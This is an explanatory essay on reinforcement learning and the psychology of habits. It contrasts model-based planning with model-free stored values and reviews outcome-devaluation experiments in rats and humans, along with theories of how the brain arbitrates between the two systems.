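# When stored rules replace planning: what learning theory says about habits, heuristics and the calculation of outcomes

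## Working out outcomes and looking up a stored answer

An animal, a person or a computer program can choose between actions by predicting what each would lead to, judging how good those outcomes would be, and picking the best action. This is planning, which the technical literature calls model-based control. It adapts quickly when circumstances change, but it takes time and effort. Another way to choose is to use an answer stored from earlier experience, without working out again what the action will bring. This is fast, but it goes wrong when the stored answer is out of date. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has just moved house. That person can work out a new route home from the office, but may take the turn towards the old address when busy talking to a friend.

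Psychologists call stored answers habits, or heuristics when the answer is a rule of thumb that ignores most of the available information. Computer scientists call them policies or cached values.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace the contrast between working out outcomes and looking up a stored answer to a dispute in the first half of the twentieth century over what a rat learns when it learns a maze. Stimulus–response theorists held that experience strengthens a connection between a situation and a movement. Edward Tolman argued that the rat forms a map of the maze and uses it to find its way. Studies of latent learning supported the map, since rats that had wandered through a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the place. Neither side had a good way to say how much calculation a map requires until the mathematics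 of sequential choice later provided one.

### The value of an action

Reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can use rewards to learn to choose well, describes such problems with a few quantities. A state *s* is the situation the learner is in, and an action *a* is something it can do there. Each action brings an immediate reward r(s,a), a number that may be zero or negative, and moves the learner to a next state *s′* with probability P(s′|s,a). The theory assumes that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The learner's task is to find a policy that yields the most reward in the long run.

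Rewards usually count for less the later they come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step ahead and 8.1 two steps ahead. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, offers three interpretations of γ. The first is that the learner cares more about the near future. The second is that the task has a probability of 1 − γ (one in ten when γ = 0.9) of ending or changing at each step, so later rewards may never arrive. The third is that discounting is a technical device that makes learning less noisy. Jensen thinks this third interpretation fits best with the usual practice of scoring artificial learners after training without a discount.

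The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes *a* in *s* and chooses as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties each of these values to the values one step later:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum over the actions *a′* available to the learner in each of them. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action the learner could take next, averaged over those states. Only the true values satisfy the equation for every state and action. If a learner's estimates are poor, the two sides differ, and the learner can reduce the difference by planning or by learning from experience.

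### What a search costs

A planner calculates the outcomes of its actions, so it needs a model of its environment. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide this model into the transitions between states, the outcomes the learner meets along the way (such as a particular food), and the utility of each outcome to the learner at that moment. Reinforcement learning normally merges outcomes and utilities into a single reward. For animals it helps to keep them separate, because a full stomach lowers the utility of food without changing where the food is.

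A planner that has a model substitutes the Bellman equation into itself. It keeps replacing each value on the right-hand side with the reward at that step plus the values one step further on, until it reaches the end of the task or runs out of time. This produces a tree of possible futures with the present state at its root.

If *b* actions are available at every step, the tree contains b^d sequences of *d* steps. With three actions, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. The tree branches further if the next state depends partly on chance. In some tasks, many sequences pass through the same few states, so a planner can work backwards from the end and avoid valuing the same state again for every route that leads to it. But Jensen describes the general problem as exponential in the planning depth, and infeasible at any reasonable size.

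A learner that has already stored the value of each action in its present state only has to compare *b* numbers and take the action with the largest. This comparison is no harder when the reward is two hundred steps away than when it is two steps away. If the learner has stored the policy itself, it finds the action with a single lookup.

A planner can also search only part of the tree. It can explore only some branches, though Daw and colleagues note that it may then miss a reward or a danger on the others. It can also stop early and use a stored value in place of the part it has not searched. Drummond and Niv compare this with the reports of expert chess players, who say they look only a few moves ahead in the middle of a game and rely on their knowledge of which positions tend to be good, but think through all the relevant lines near the end.

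### Learning values from prediction errors

Stored values need not come from a search at all. A model-free learner acquires them from experience, without learning what each action leads to. The best-known method, Q-learning, corrects one value after every action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The prediction error, in square brackets, is the reward the learner has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached, minus the value it had expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that the learner corrects in each update.

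The rule has the same form as the Bellman equation, except that it uses the one state that actually followed instead of the average over all the states that might have. Many small corrections average out the chance variation in which state follows. Dolan and Dayan also point out that the learner uses its own next prediction instead of waiting for all the later rewards, which it would need to measure its error exactly. This lets it learn at every step, but its early updates are unreliable because they rest on other estimates that are still wrong.

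According to Jensen, Q-learning is certain to reach the best policy only with vanishingly small learning rates and unlimited experience of every action in every state. No animal meets these conditions. Still, with enough practice in a stable environment, the stored value comes close to what a full search would return, and the two kinds of learner make the same choices. Changing the situation helps to tell them apart by their choices.

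### Two levers

Suppose a learner stands at a junction. Turning left leads to lever A, which delivers food pellets worth 10, and turning right leads to lever B, which delivers sugar water worth 8. The turn itself earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so a planner and a well-practised model-free learner both go left.

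The pellets now become worthless, and both learners find this out elsewhere, for instance by eating pellets in another room and falling ill. The planner replaces the 10 with 0, calculates that left is now worth 0 and right still 7.2, and turns right on its next trip. The model-free learner cannot use this information to update its stored values, 9 for turning left and 10 for pressing lever A, because neither is linked to pellets. With a learning rate of 0.5, it continues as follows.

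| Trip | Stored values at the junction (left, right) | Choice | Value of left after the trip | Value of lever A after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 7.2 | left | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 9, 7.2 | left | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.75, 7.2 | right | 6.75 | 2.5 |

On the first trip, turning left produces no prediction error, because it leads to lever A, which has a stored value of 10, and 0.9 × 10 is the 9 that the learner expected. Pressing the lever produces an error of 0 − 10 = −10, and adding half of that error lowers the lever's value to 5. On the second trip, the error at the junction is therefore 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5. The value of turning left falls to 6.75, and the learner turns right on the third trip.

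Two wasted trips may seem a small price, but the example flatters the model-free learner. A learning rate of 0.5 is high for a noisy environment, where small corrections are safer, and at a rate of 0.1 the same learner would go left nine times before it changed. Distance makes matters worse, because under this rule bad news travels back only one state per trip. One extra corridor between the junction and each lever raises the number of wasted trips from two to four, even at the original rate. (Some versions of the algorithm correct several past states at once, which shortens the delay.)

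A model-free learner can miss an improvement. If the pellets keep their value and the value of the sugar water rises to 12, a planner that has tasted the better drink elsewhere values the right turn at 10.8 and switches. A model-free learner that always chooses the action with the larger stored value never turns right, so it never finds the better drink. To find it, the learner must sometimes choose the action with the lower stored value. If it picks a direction at random on one trip in ten, it will turn right about once in twenty trips.

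Drummond and Niv explain why even a cleverer method of updating could not correct a stored value when an outcome changes. The value is a sum of expected future rewards, and the learner has stored the sum without the individual rewards that make it up. Even if it were told that the pellets were poisonous, it would not know how much to subtract, or from which values.

Jensen ran a larger version of the comparison on a simulated grid, in which an agent lost 1 point for an ordinary step, lost 100 for walking off a cliff and earned 50 for reaching the goal. The planner found a good route in fewer attempts than a Q-learner but needed much more computing time for each attempt. In a further run, Jensen moved the goal after forty attempts. The planner changed its route quickly, while a learner that relied on stored values had no comparable way to adjust. Jensen gave the planner the new rewards directly,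 so the result concerns how fast a planner can use such knowledge and leaves open how it would acquire it.

### Devaluation in the laboratory

Psychologists ran a version of the two-lever example before anyone described it in these terms. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that makes the rat ill. Next, the experimenter lets the rat press the lever again and counts the presses. A rat that presses less than it otherwise would has used what it knows about the food, while psychologists call the behaviour a habit if the rat presses just as much. Rats do both, depending partly on how long they have trained.

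During the final test the lever delivers no food. If the spoiled food still arrived, every delivery would produce a prediction error, and a model-free learner would soon give up too, as the one at the junction did on its third trip. The food is withheld so that the test measures only what the animal knew beforehand.

This precaution creates another problem, because animals press less anyway once the food stops coming. Daw and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to give the same unrewarded test to a second group whose food has kept its value. In the example, a model-free learner treats a missing pellet and a worthless pellet as the same event, a reward of 0 where it expected 10, so its pressing should fade at the same rate in both groups. A planner in the devalued group should press less from the start. The evidence is therefore the difference between the groups, since a drop within either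 one proves little.

Dolan and Dayan write that goal-directed behaviour should reflect knowledge that the action produces the outcome, and that the animal should want the outcome at the moment of choice. Devaluation tests the second criterion. To test the first, an experimenter can make the food equally available whether or not the rat presses the lever. A goal-directed rat then presses less, because pressing no longer gains it anything.

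An animal can also fail the devaluation test without acting from habit. An animal that plans would keep working for the food if it had not yet found out how little it now likes it. Some actions change only if the animal has met the food again in its devalued state, either when sated or after the illness, before the test begins. Psychologists call this incentive learning because they assume that the renewed contact teaches the animal the food's lower utility. Daw and colleagues dispute that explanation but agree on the pattern, and they note that habits usually persist with or without the extra experience. Giving the animal that experience is therefore a way to rule out the possibility that it was planning but did not yet know the food's lower value.

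### What a rule might store

The word "rule" covers at least three kinds of memory. At the junction, a learner might store only an action, "turn left". It might instead store a value for each action, 9 for left and 7.2 for right. Or it might store a prediction that left leads to pellets and right to sugar water, and look up separately what each is worth. The successor representation, a stored forecast of which states will follow, is the best-known example of this third kind.

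When the pellets lose their worth, a learner using a stored action or a stored value still goes left, so the first trip cannot show which it was using. The learner with a stored prediction multiplies 0.9 by the new worth of 0 and turns right at once, passing the devaluation test without searching a tree. But if someone swapped the two levers, its prediction would be wrong until new experience corrected it, whereas a planner that knew of the swap could adjust immediately. So an animal that responds to devaluation must have some information about the outcome, but it need not be planning step by step. An animal that does not respond may have stored a value or merely an action, and theories of habit disagree about which.

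They also differ on how a learner moves from planning to rules. As long as nothing changes in the maze, a planner compares 9 with 7.2 on every trip and reaches the same answer. It may stop calculating because its stored values have become more accurate than its model. Or the stored values may be no more accurate, but calculating takes more time than any likely correction is worth. A third possibility is that the learner makes no such comparison, and repeating an action strengthens it whatever the outcome. The first account requires the learner to keep track of its own errors, and the second requires it to keep track of the value of its time. The third requires only a record of what it has done before, which would give it no reason to start calculating again when the pellets go bad.

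## The view that the more reliable estimate takes control

A brain that can both plan and store values needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain estimates how reliable each answer is and acts on the more reliable one. In this theory, planning and stored values serve the same goal, and a stored value takes over where it is likely to be more accurate. Some economists had instead described habits and impulses as interference with a rational planner.

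### Two estimates of one value

The model describes a standard experiment in which a hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a tray (the food magazine), and the rat has to enter the magazine to eat. A trial counts as 1 if it ends with food and 0 if it ends without. The model does not discount delayed rewards, so the value Q(s,a) of an action is the probability that it will eventually lead to food if the rat chooses well afterwards.

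Both controllers estimate this probability. Their estimates are uncertain, so each represents the probability as a distribution over values between 0 and 1. The planner estimates which states follow which actions and which final states bring food, then searches the tree to work out what those estimates imply for Q(s,a). The model-free controller stores a distribution for each action. After each step, it adjusts the distribution for the action just taken to agree better with those stored for the next state.

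The variance of a distribution measures its spread, and Daw and colleagues use it as the controller's uncertainty. Their rule for arbitration is short:

Q(s,a) = the planner's mean if the planner's variance is smaller, and the stored mean otherwise

The rat then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where a larger β makes it favour the best action more strongly. The model compares the variances separately for each action in each state, so a rat could press the lever from habit and then plan its visit to the magazine. In each case the model uses the more certain estimate, even if it is the lower of the two.

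Uncertainty here means ignorance about the value, as distinct from randomness in the reward. Suppose a rat starts with no idea how often pressing a lever produces a reward, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The variance of its belief is about 0.083. After 5 rewards in 10 presses, its best estimate is 0.5 and the variance is 0.019. After 50 rewards in 100 presses, the best estimate is still 0.5, but the variance has fallen to 0.002. The rat can't predict the outcome of the next press any better than before, but it knows the probability of reward more precisely.

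### Why planning leads early and can lose its lead

Planning makes better use of scarce data because every observation goes into one model, and the next search can use it at every state. Suppose a rat already knows that pressing the lever drops a pellet, then discovers that entering the magazine lets it eat the pellet. The planner can raise its value for the lever press at once. The model-free controller cannot do so until the rat next presses, because its rule passes value back only one state at a time. In every simulation that Daw and colleagues ran, the two controllers started equally uncertain, and the planner was less uncertain early in training.

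In the model, the task can change without warning, so old observations gradually lose their relevance. Each controller in effect relies on a window of recent trials, and its uncertainty levels off above zero, whereas it would keep shrinking with practice if the task never changed. The limited window hurts the controller that needs more data more than it hurts the planner. If nothing else were involved, the planner would therefore remain the more certain of the two however long the rat trained.

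The lead can disappear because of a further assumption, that a planner loses accuracy when it searches only part of a large tree. Daw and colleagues represent this loss as noise that builds up with each step of the search. A stored value needs no search, so it has no such noise. The variances in this table are invented to show how the assumptions combine.

| Action and training | Planner: limited data | Planner: search noise | Planner: total | Stored value: total | In control |
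|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.040 | planner |
| Lever, extensive training | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.014 | stored value |
| Magazine, extensive training | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.013 | planner |
| Lever, extensive training, two actions and two foods | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.026 | planner |

The planner's advantage when data are limited shrinks with training. For the lever, it eventually becomes smaller than the noise from two steps of search, and the stored value becomes the more reliable estimate. Entering the magazine is only one step from the food, so search adds half as much noise and the planner remains more reliable. If the rat has two actions and two foods to learn about, it has less recent experience of each, which preserves the planner's early advantage.

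Much of the explanation therefore depends on search noise, which Daw and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Their simulated task with one lever has only four states, few enough to search completely, so the noise has to represent difficulties that a rat meets in larger problems. The planner's early lead is not guaranteed either. Lee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning*, point out that in a single task, learning a model and planning with it may take longer than learning good actions directly.

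### What overtrained rats do

The four rows of the table correspond to four results from devaluation experiments. After moderate training to press one lever for one food, rats pressed less once the food had lost its value. After extensive training on the same task, rats pressed about as much whether or not the food had lost its value. In a more complex version, rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. Even after extensive training, they did less of whichever action had earned the devalued food. Response rates in these unrewarded tests stayed below about ten actions a minute, so the groups differed by a few presses a minute.

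Daw and colleagues call the evidence for the fourth result, on magazine visits, less persuasive. Overtrained rats still visited the magazine less when the food had lost its value, even though lever pressing at that stage is normally insensitive to the loss. But the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled the control group with two groups of brain-damaged rats, and few other studies had reported on magazine visits after overtraining. Daw and colleagues cite some indirect support from a task with no lever, where a signal announced the food and magazine visits also remained sensitive to its value after extensive training.

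Their simulations covered up to about 100 rewarded trials and reproduced all four results. The researchers tried to match the pattern of sensitivity but not the rats' actual rates. They already knew the findings when they built the model, so the agreement shows that one principle can account for all four results, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

*Hierarchical Action Control* describes an older account that needs no estimate of uncertainty. In this account, each rewarded press strengthens a link between the situation and the response until the link outweighs the rat's knowledge of the outcome. This explains why long training produces habits. On its own, it does not explain why an equally trained rat stays sensitive to the outcome when it has a second action and a second food, so the reliability rule has an advantage there.

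### Damage to one controller

If the brain contains two controllers, damage to one should leave the other in charge. Experiments on rats found this for both controllers. Some rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum (the outer, upper part of a structure deep in the forebrain) or a depleted supply of the chemical messenger dopamine there. They learned the task fairly normally but stayed sensitive to devaluation despite overtraining. Rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum, or to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex, ignored devaluation even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues list similar losses of sensitivity after damage to the basolateral amygdala and the gustatory cortex in rats, and to the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys.

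The most informative case is the infralimbic cortex, which lies close to the prelimbic area. When experimenters temporarily silenced it in rats that had already formed a habit, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Evidently the overtrained rats still knew what outcome the lever produced, but this knowledge no longer controlled their pressing. Daw and colleagues suggest that this area may take part in the arbitration, since it is not part of the classic habit circuit.

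Brain areas do not match controllers as neatly as this suggests. Dolan and Dayan report that prelimbic damage abolishes goal-directed behaviour if it occurs before training but not after. The area thus seems necessary for learning what an action leads to, while some other area can use that knowledge later. The lesion experiments also cannot show how control passes from one system to the other in a healthy animal. They fit the reliability rule and the account of gradually strengthening links equally well.

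### Looking for the comparison in the brain

In *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) used brain scans of people to study the comparison itself. They reported a mechanism that divides control according to how reliable each system's predictions are. The reliability of the planner's model depends on state prediction errors, which occur when an action leads somewhere unexpected. The reliability of the stored values depends on reward prediction errors, the kind that drive Q-learning. A review, *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, places the signals for both reliabilities in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, towards the front of the brain.

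*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* reports a replication by the same group. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both systems, and most closely that of whichever system was more reliable on that trial. The two reliabilities correlated only weakly (below 0.3), so the researchers could separate their effects. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, an overlapping region on the right side responded when people weighed what they had learned from others against what they had learned alone. The region may therefore compare sources of information more generally.

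These are correlations, and a region could track reliability without affecting which system takes control. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people rely more on model-free control. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working-memory capacity. These results show that planning depends on the prefrontal cortex, but they don't test whether the brain assigns control by comparing reliability, because the study didn't disrupt the region that carries the reliability signals.

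Reliability in the imaging work also differs slightly from uncertainty in the original model. A rat that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time has no uncertainty about the lever's value, yet every press still produces a prediction error, because the reward is always either more or less than 0.5. A brain that judged its controllers only by the size of recent errors would rate this accurate estimate as unreliable. The brain may also combine planned and stored values instead of choosing between them, since the review describes a weighted sum of the two in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Daw and colleagues had mentioned averaging as an alternative to their rule.

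### Attempts to create habits in people

The central fact the theory explains is the effect of long practice, which has proved hard to reproduce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported doing so in 2009. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, M&Ms and Fritos, while an abstract image on the screen signalled which snack was available. One group trained for a day and the other for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it, and returned to the keys for a test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the three-day group kept pressing. Brain scans of the three-day group showed growing activity in the posterior putamen, which Dolan and Dayan relate to the rat's dorsolateral striatum.

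de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then published five failures to find such an effect, which two laboratories had accumulated between 2011 and 2016.

| Task | People | Practice for each signal | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
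| Respond to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials | Experimenters removed the threat of one noise |
| Press keys for points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials, in the same people | Instructions said that some outcomes no longer earned points |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 12 or 72 blocks | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 16 or 96 blocks | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

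The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure. In New York, the one-day group pressed an average of 1,897 times in training and the three-day group 8,642 times. Both groups then favoured the snack they still wanted, and to a similar degree. In Amsterdam, the averages were 2,105 and 11,407 presses, and the two groups again responded alike. The Bayes factors in these two experiments and in the points task were all close to four, meaning the results were about four times as probable if extra practice did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did. De Wit and colleagues call this moderate evidence. From the size of Tricomi's effect, they had calculated that 16 people in total would be enough to detect it.

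The participants were not entirely goal-directed. In both snack experiments they still pressed somewhat for the food they no longer wanted, but extra practice did not increase this. In Amsterdam, the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but their choices were no less flexible. Actions can evidently come to feel more automatic without any sign of habit in the devaluation test.

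Small differences in procedure could matter. Tricomi's participants were in a noisy scanner, which may have made it harder for them to plan. They were also told only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, so the one-day group took the test soon after hearing this and the three-day group took it two days later. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect this detail is minor, but Tricomi's two groups may have differed in how well they remembered the instruction.

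The schedule of rewards might also explain some of the failures. On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of responses. If one press in ten pays, someone who speeds up from 60 to 120 presses a minute doubles the reward from 6 to 12. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If a reward becomes available every ten seconds on average, both rates of pressing earn about 6 rewards a minute, so the learner sees little connection between pressing faster and earning more. Animal studies found less sensitivity to devaluation after interval schedules than after ratio schedules, and Dolan and Dayan name long training on an interval schedule, with one action and one outcome, as the notable route to habits. The shock, noise and points tasks rewarded every correct response, so they were poorly suited to producing habits. But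 the New York and Amsterdam experiments used an interval schedule and still failed.

The reliability rule, as Daw and colleagues simulated it, does not explain the difference between the two schedules. Their task consists of separate trials without a clock, so it cannot distinguish the schedules. To do so, the model would have to represent time and show that an interval schedule makes the planner's estimates relatively more uncertain.

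The rule can, however, explain many of the failures in human experiments. The key presses were one step from a picture of food, much as a rat's visit to the magazine is one step from food, and participants had two responses and two foods to learn about. In the model, the planner stays in control under those conditions. But if this explanation is right, Tricomi's positive result is the anomaly. The explanation could be tested by training people on one long sequence of actions that leads to one reward, then checking whether the early actions become insensitive to the reward's value before the later ones.

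Later work has not settled the matter. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people playing a phone game did become less sensitive to devaluation with longer training. But the more engaged players, who had practised more and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding began to prevent the reward, and also failed to detect habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responding within about an hour. About half the participants had to be excluded from the first version and about 30% from the second, and nobody has yet checked whether the task measures the same thing as other habit tasks.

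### Habits that appear under time pressure

People may form habits with practice and then override them before they act. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019) by controlling how long people had to prepare. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped after learning the associations, which took about 40 trials on average. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the images and let everyone learn the new arrangement.

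In the test, participants had to press a key on the last of a series of tones, and the image appeared at varying times before that tone. When they had little time, the well-practised group pressed the old key more often than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the groups no longer differed. Hardwick and colleagues conclude that the brain prepares the practised response quickly, then replaces it if a slower, goal-directed process finishes in time.

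Several research groups have repeated the finding that old responses appear mainly under time pressure, but it may not extend to devaluation. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all, and then a test with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. One group, of 28 people, had to change their responses to two of the four signals. With less than half a second to prepare, they responded correctly to 89% of the unchanged signals and 64% of the changed ones. When they had more than 1.1 seconds, they made the old, mistaken responses about 28 percentage points less often.

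The 29 people in the other group learned that one outcome had lost its value and that they should stop responding for it. They held back on about 83% of those trials even with the least time, and extra time did not improve this. After allowing for a general reluctance to respond under pressure, Rafei and colleagues found slightly more habit-like behaviour at short times, but the effect was far smaller than in the group that switched responses. Stopping a response may be easier than replacing it with another. Everyone trained for six days, so the experiment cannot show whether shorter training would have given the same result.

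Rafei and colleagues also found that knowledge of which outcome went with which signal fell from 93% correct in the first session to 79% before the test. People who knew less tended to discriminate less between the valued and devalued outcomes, so an apparent habit can come from poor knowledge of the outcome. *The evaluation of devaluation*, another paper from 2026, adds that people who plan can look habitual if the procedure fails to make the outcome unattractive.

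The time-pressure results are hard to explain with a rule based only on accuracy. The same person, with the same training, gives the old answer early and the new one a few hundred milliseconds later, without learning anything in between about either controller's accuracy. Daw and colleagues could reply that a planner's estimates are highly uncertain until it finishes its search, so the stored answer would control early responses but not later ones. But the theory would then have to include search time, and the speed of the search would explain the result at least as much as the quality of the data does.

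### Practice as a store of finished calculations

Haith and Krakauer (2018), in *The multiple effects of practice*, offer a different explanation of where the stored answers come from. They propose that practice stores the results of frequent calculations in a form that the brain can look up instantly, which saves the effort of repeating the calculation each time the same decision comes up. This would explain why, after practice, a person responds faster, has attention to spare for other tasks, and persists with the old response when the task changes. For example, a driver who practised with the gear lever on one side may reach towards the door when driving abroad.

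In the model of Daw and colleagues, the two controllers learn in parallel from the same experience, and the model-free controller does not use the planner's results. In Haith and Krakauer's account, stored answers can be copies of those results. Flexibility is then lost for a different reason, because the brain reuses an old result without necessarily having judged it more reliable than a new calculation.

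Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) built a working version of this idea in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*. Their simulated rat plans its route through a maze with ten locations and saves its evaluations of the possible routes. It reuses these evaluations once they pass an accuracy test, and returns to planning if it detects that the reward has moved. If it misses the change, it repeats the old route, much like an overtrained animal.

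Lesion studies in rats are evidence against the strongest form of the copying account. Rats with damage to the brain areas that support planning still learn to press the lever, and they behave habitually from early on. If the damage stopped them planning altogether, their stored answers could hardly be copies of plans. But some ability to plan may survive the damage, and copying may still add to what the model-free controller learns.

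Haith and Krakauer note that when a calculation has several steps, the brain might store only one of them. A driver who sees a red light has to decide to stop and then work out which pedal to press. If practice has stored only the link from the light to stopping, the driver would cope with swapped pedals but would keep stopping at red if the rules of the road changed. If practice has stored only the link from stopping to the pedal, the driver would adapt to the new rules but press the wrong pedal if the pedals were swapped. The same person can therefore look habitual or flexible depending on what the experimenter changes, and speed, reduced mental effort and inflexibility need not develop together. Haith and Krakauer cite an experiment by Economides and colleagues in which practice let people do a second task at the same time while their choices stayed goal-directed.

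### Results that would count against the rule

The reliability rule is easy to fit to results after the fact. If a rat remains goal-directed for longer than expected, a modeller can assume less search noise or a faster-changing world, and the simulation will reproduce the result. For a fair test, experimenters have to change one controller's uncertainty in a known direction and predict beforehand how this will affect the rat's sensitivity to devaluation.

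Daw and colleagues suggest several such tests. Unexpected changes in the task should favour planning, because they make relevant data scarce. It would count against the rule if animals formed habits sooner in a frequently changing task than in a stable one. The way the task's states connect should also matter. Stored values should do relatively well if each state can lead at random to many others, and planning should do well if many states lead to one. Two tasks could differ only in this respect, with the same number of steps, the same rewards and the same amount of practice. If habits appeared equally early in both, it would be hard to maintain that relative uncertainty decides which system takes control.

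Daw and colleagues explain incentive learning by suggesting that renewed contact with a devalued food makes the planner's estimate of its value, which was already largely correct, more certain. This helps the estimate override the stored value. Their boldest prediction is that rats without a working habit system should not need the contact, because no stored value competes for control. If such rats still had to taste the food first, that would support the usual explanation, that contact teaches them the food's new value, and somewhat weaken the case for the reliability rule.

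There is also evidence against the assumption that habits are stored values. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who planned more in a separate choice task adjusted better to devaluation, while the strength of their model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. If stored values caused the failures to adjust, people who relied on them more should have failed more often. The brain might still use some form of reliability to choose between planning and habit, but a habit that stores no values would have no estimate of reward whose variance the brain could compare.

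## The view that planning is used when it repays its cost

The reliability rule ranks two answers by their accuracy and leaves out the time it takes to produce them. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a theory that includes this time. They assume that planning is accurate but slow, while stored values are available at once but slow to change. In their account, the brain plans when it expects to gain more from a better choice than it would lose by waiting. A habit can therefore take over even when planning would be more accurate.

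### The value of knowing before choosing

The theory keeps the idea that the model-free controller stores a distribution for the value of each action. From these distributions the learner works out how useful it would be to know an action's true value. Knowing it helps only if it changes the choice. Either the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or an action that looked inferior turns out to be better than the favourite. If an action's true value is *x*, the gain from learning it is:

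- the runner-up's stored mean minus *x*, if the action is the favourite and *x* is below that mean
- *x* minus the favourite's stored mean, if the action is not the favourite and *x* is above that mean
- zero in all other cases

The value of perfect information, or VPI, is the average of this gain over all possible values of *x*, weighted by their probabilities. The learner can calculate VPI from its stored distributions alone, before deciding whether to plan.

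Planning delays action, and discounting makes delayed rewards worth less. Suppose a task repeats indefinitely, a learner earns R̄ per second on average, and the discount factor is γ per second. The learner's future rewards are worth roughly R̄/(1 − γ), which is 50 if R̄ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. Planning for one second before acting delays all of them and lowers their worth to 49.5. The loss of 0.5 equals what the learner earns in an average second.

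More generally, a learner that acts at once expects the stored value Q. A learner that first plans for τ seconds expects a better result that comes later, worth γ^τ(Q + VPI). Planning is the better course if

VPI > Q(γ^−τ − 1)

When γ is close to 1, the term in brackets is approximately (1 − γ)τ, and (1 − γ)Q is approximately R̄. The condition then becomes

VPI > R̄τ

The learner should plan when the value of perfect information exceeds the average reward rate multiplied by the time planning takes. It applies this test to each action separately, so it may plan for one action and use the stored mean for another.

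Suppose a learner knows that action A is worth 10. Its stored value for action B is 8, the mean of two equally likely values, 4 and 12. Without planning, the learner takes A. If planning showed that B was worth 12, the learner would switch and gain 2, but if B was worth 4, it would still take A and gain nothing. The average gain from planning is therefore 1. If planning takes one second and the learner earns 0.5 per second, it gives up 0.5 while it thinks, so planning is worthwhile. If it earns 2 per second, it would give up 2 and should take A immediately.

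Now suppose practice narrows the possible values of B to 7 or 9. The learner is still uncertain about B, but neither value beats 10, so thinking about B is worth nothing, even if the learner has no other use for the time. If B were equally likely to be worth 9 or 11, the learner would be no more uncertain, yet knowing B's value would be worth 0.5. Uncertainty makes thinking worthwhile only if it could change the choice. The reliability rule doesn't take this into account, because it compares two estimates of the same action without comparing that action with the others.

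### How practice removes the reason to plan

Keramati and colleagues simulated a rat that learned to press a lever and collect food from a magazine. They made the food aversive after either 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, planning was still worthwhile, and the rat stopped preferring the lever as soon as the test began. With longer training, the rat stopped planning after about 100 trials, because the stored values of the two available actions had moved so far apart that correcting them was unlikely to change its choice. Devaluation therefore did not affect its choices at first.

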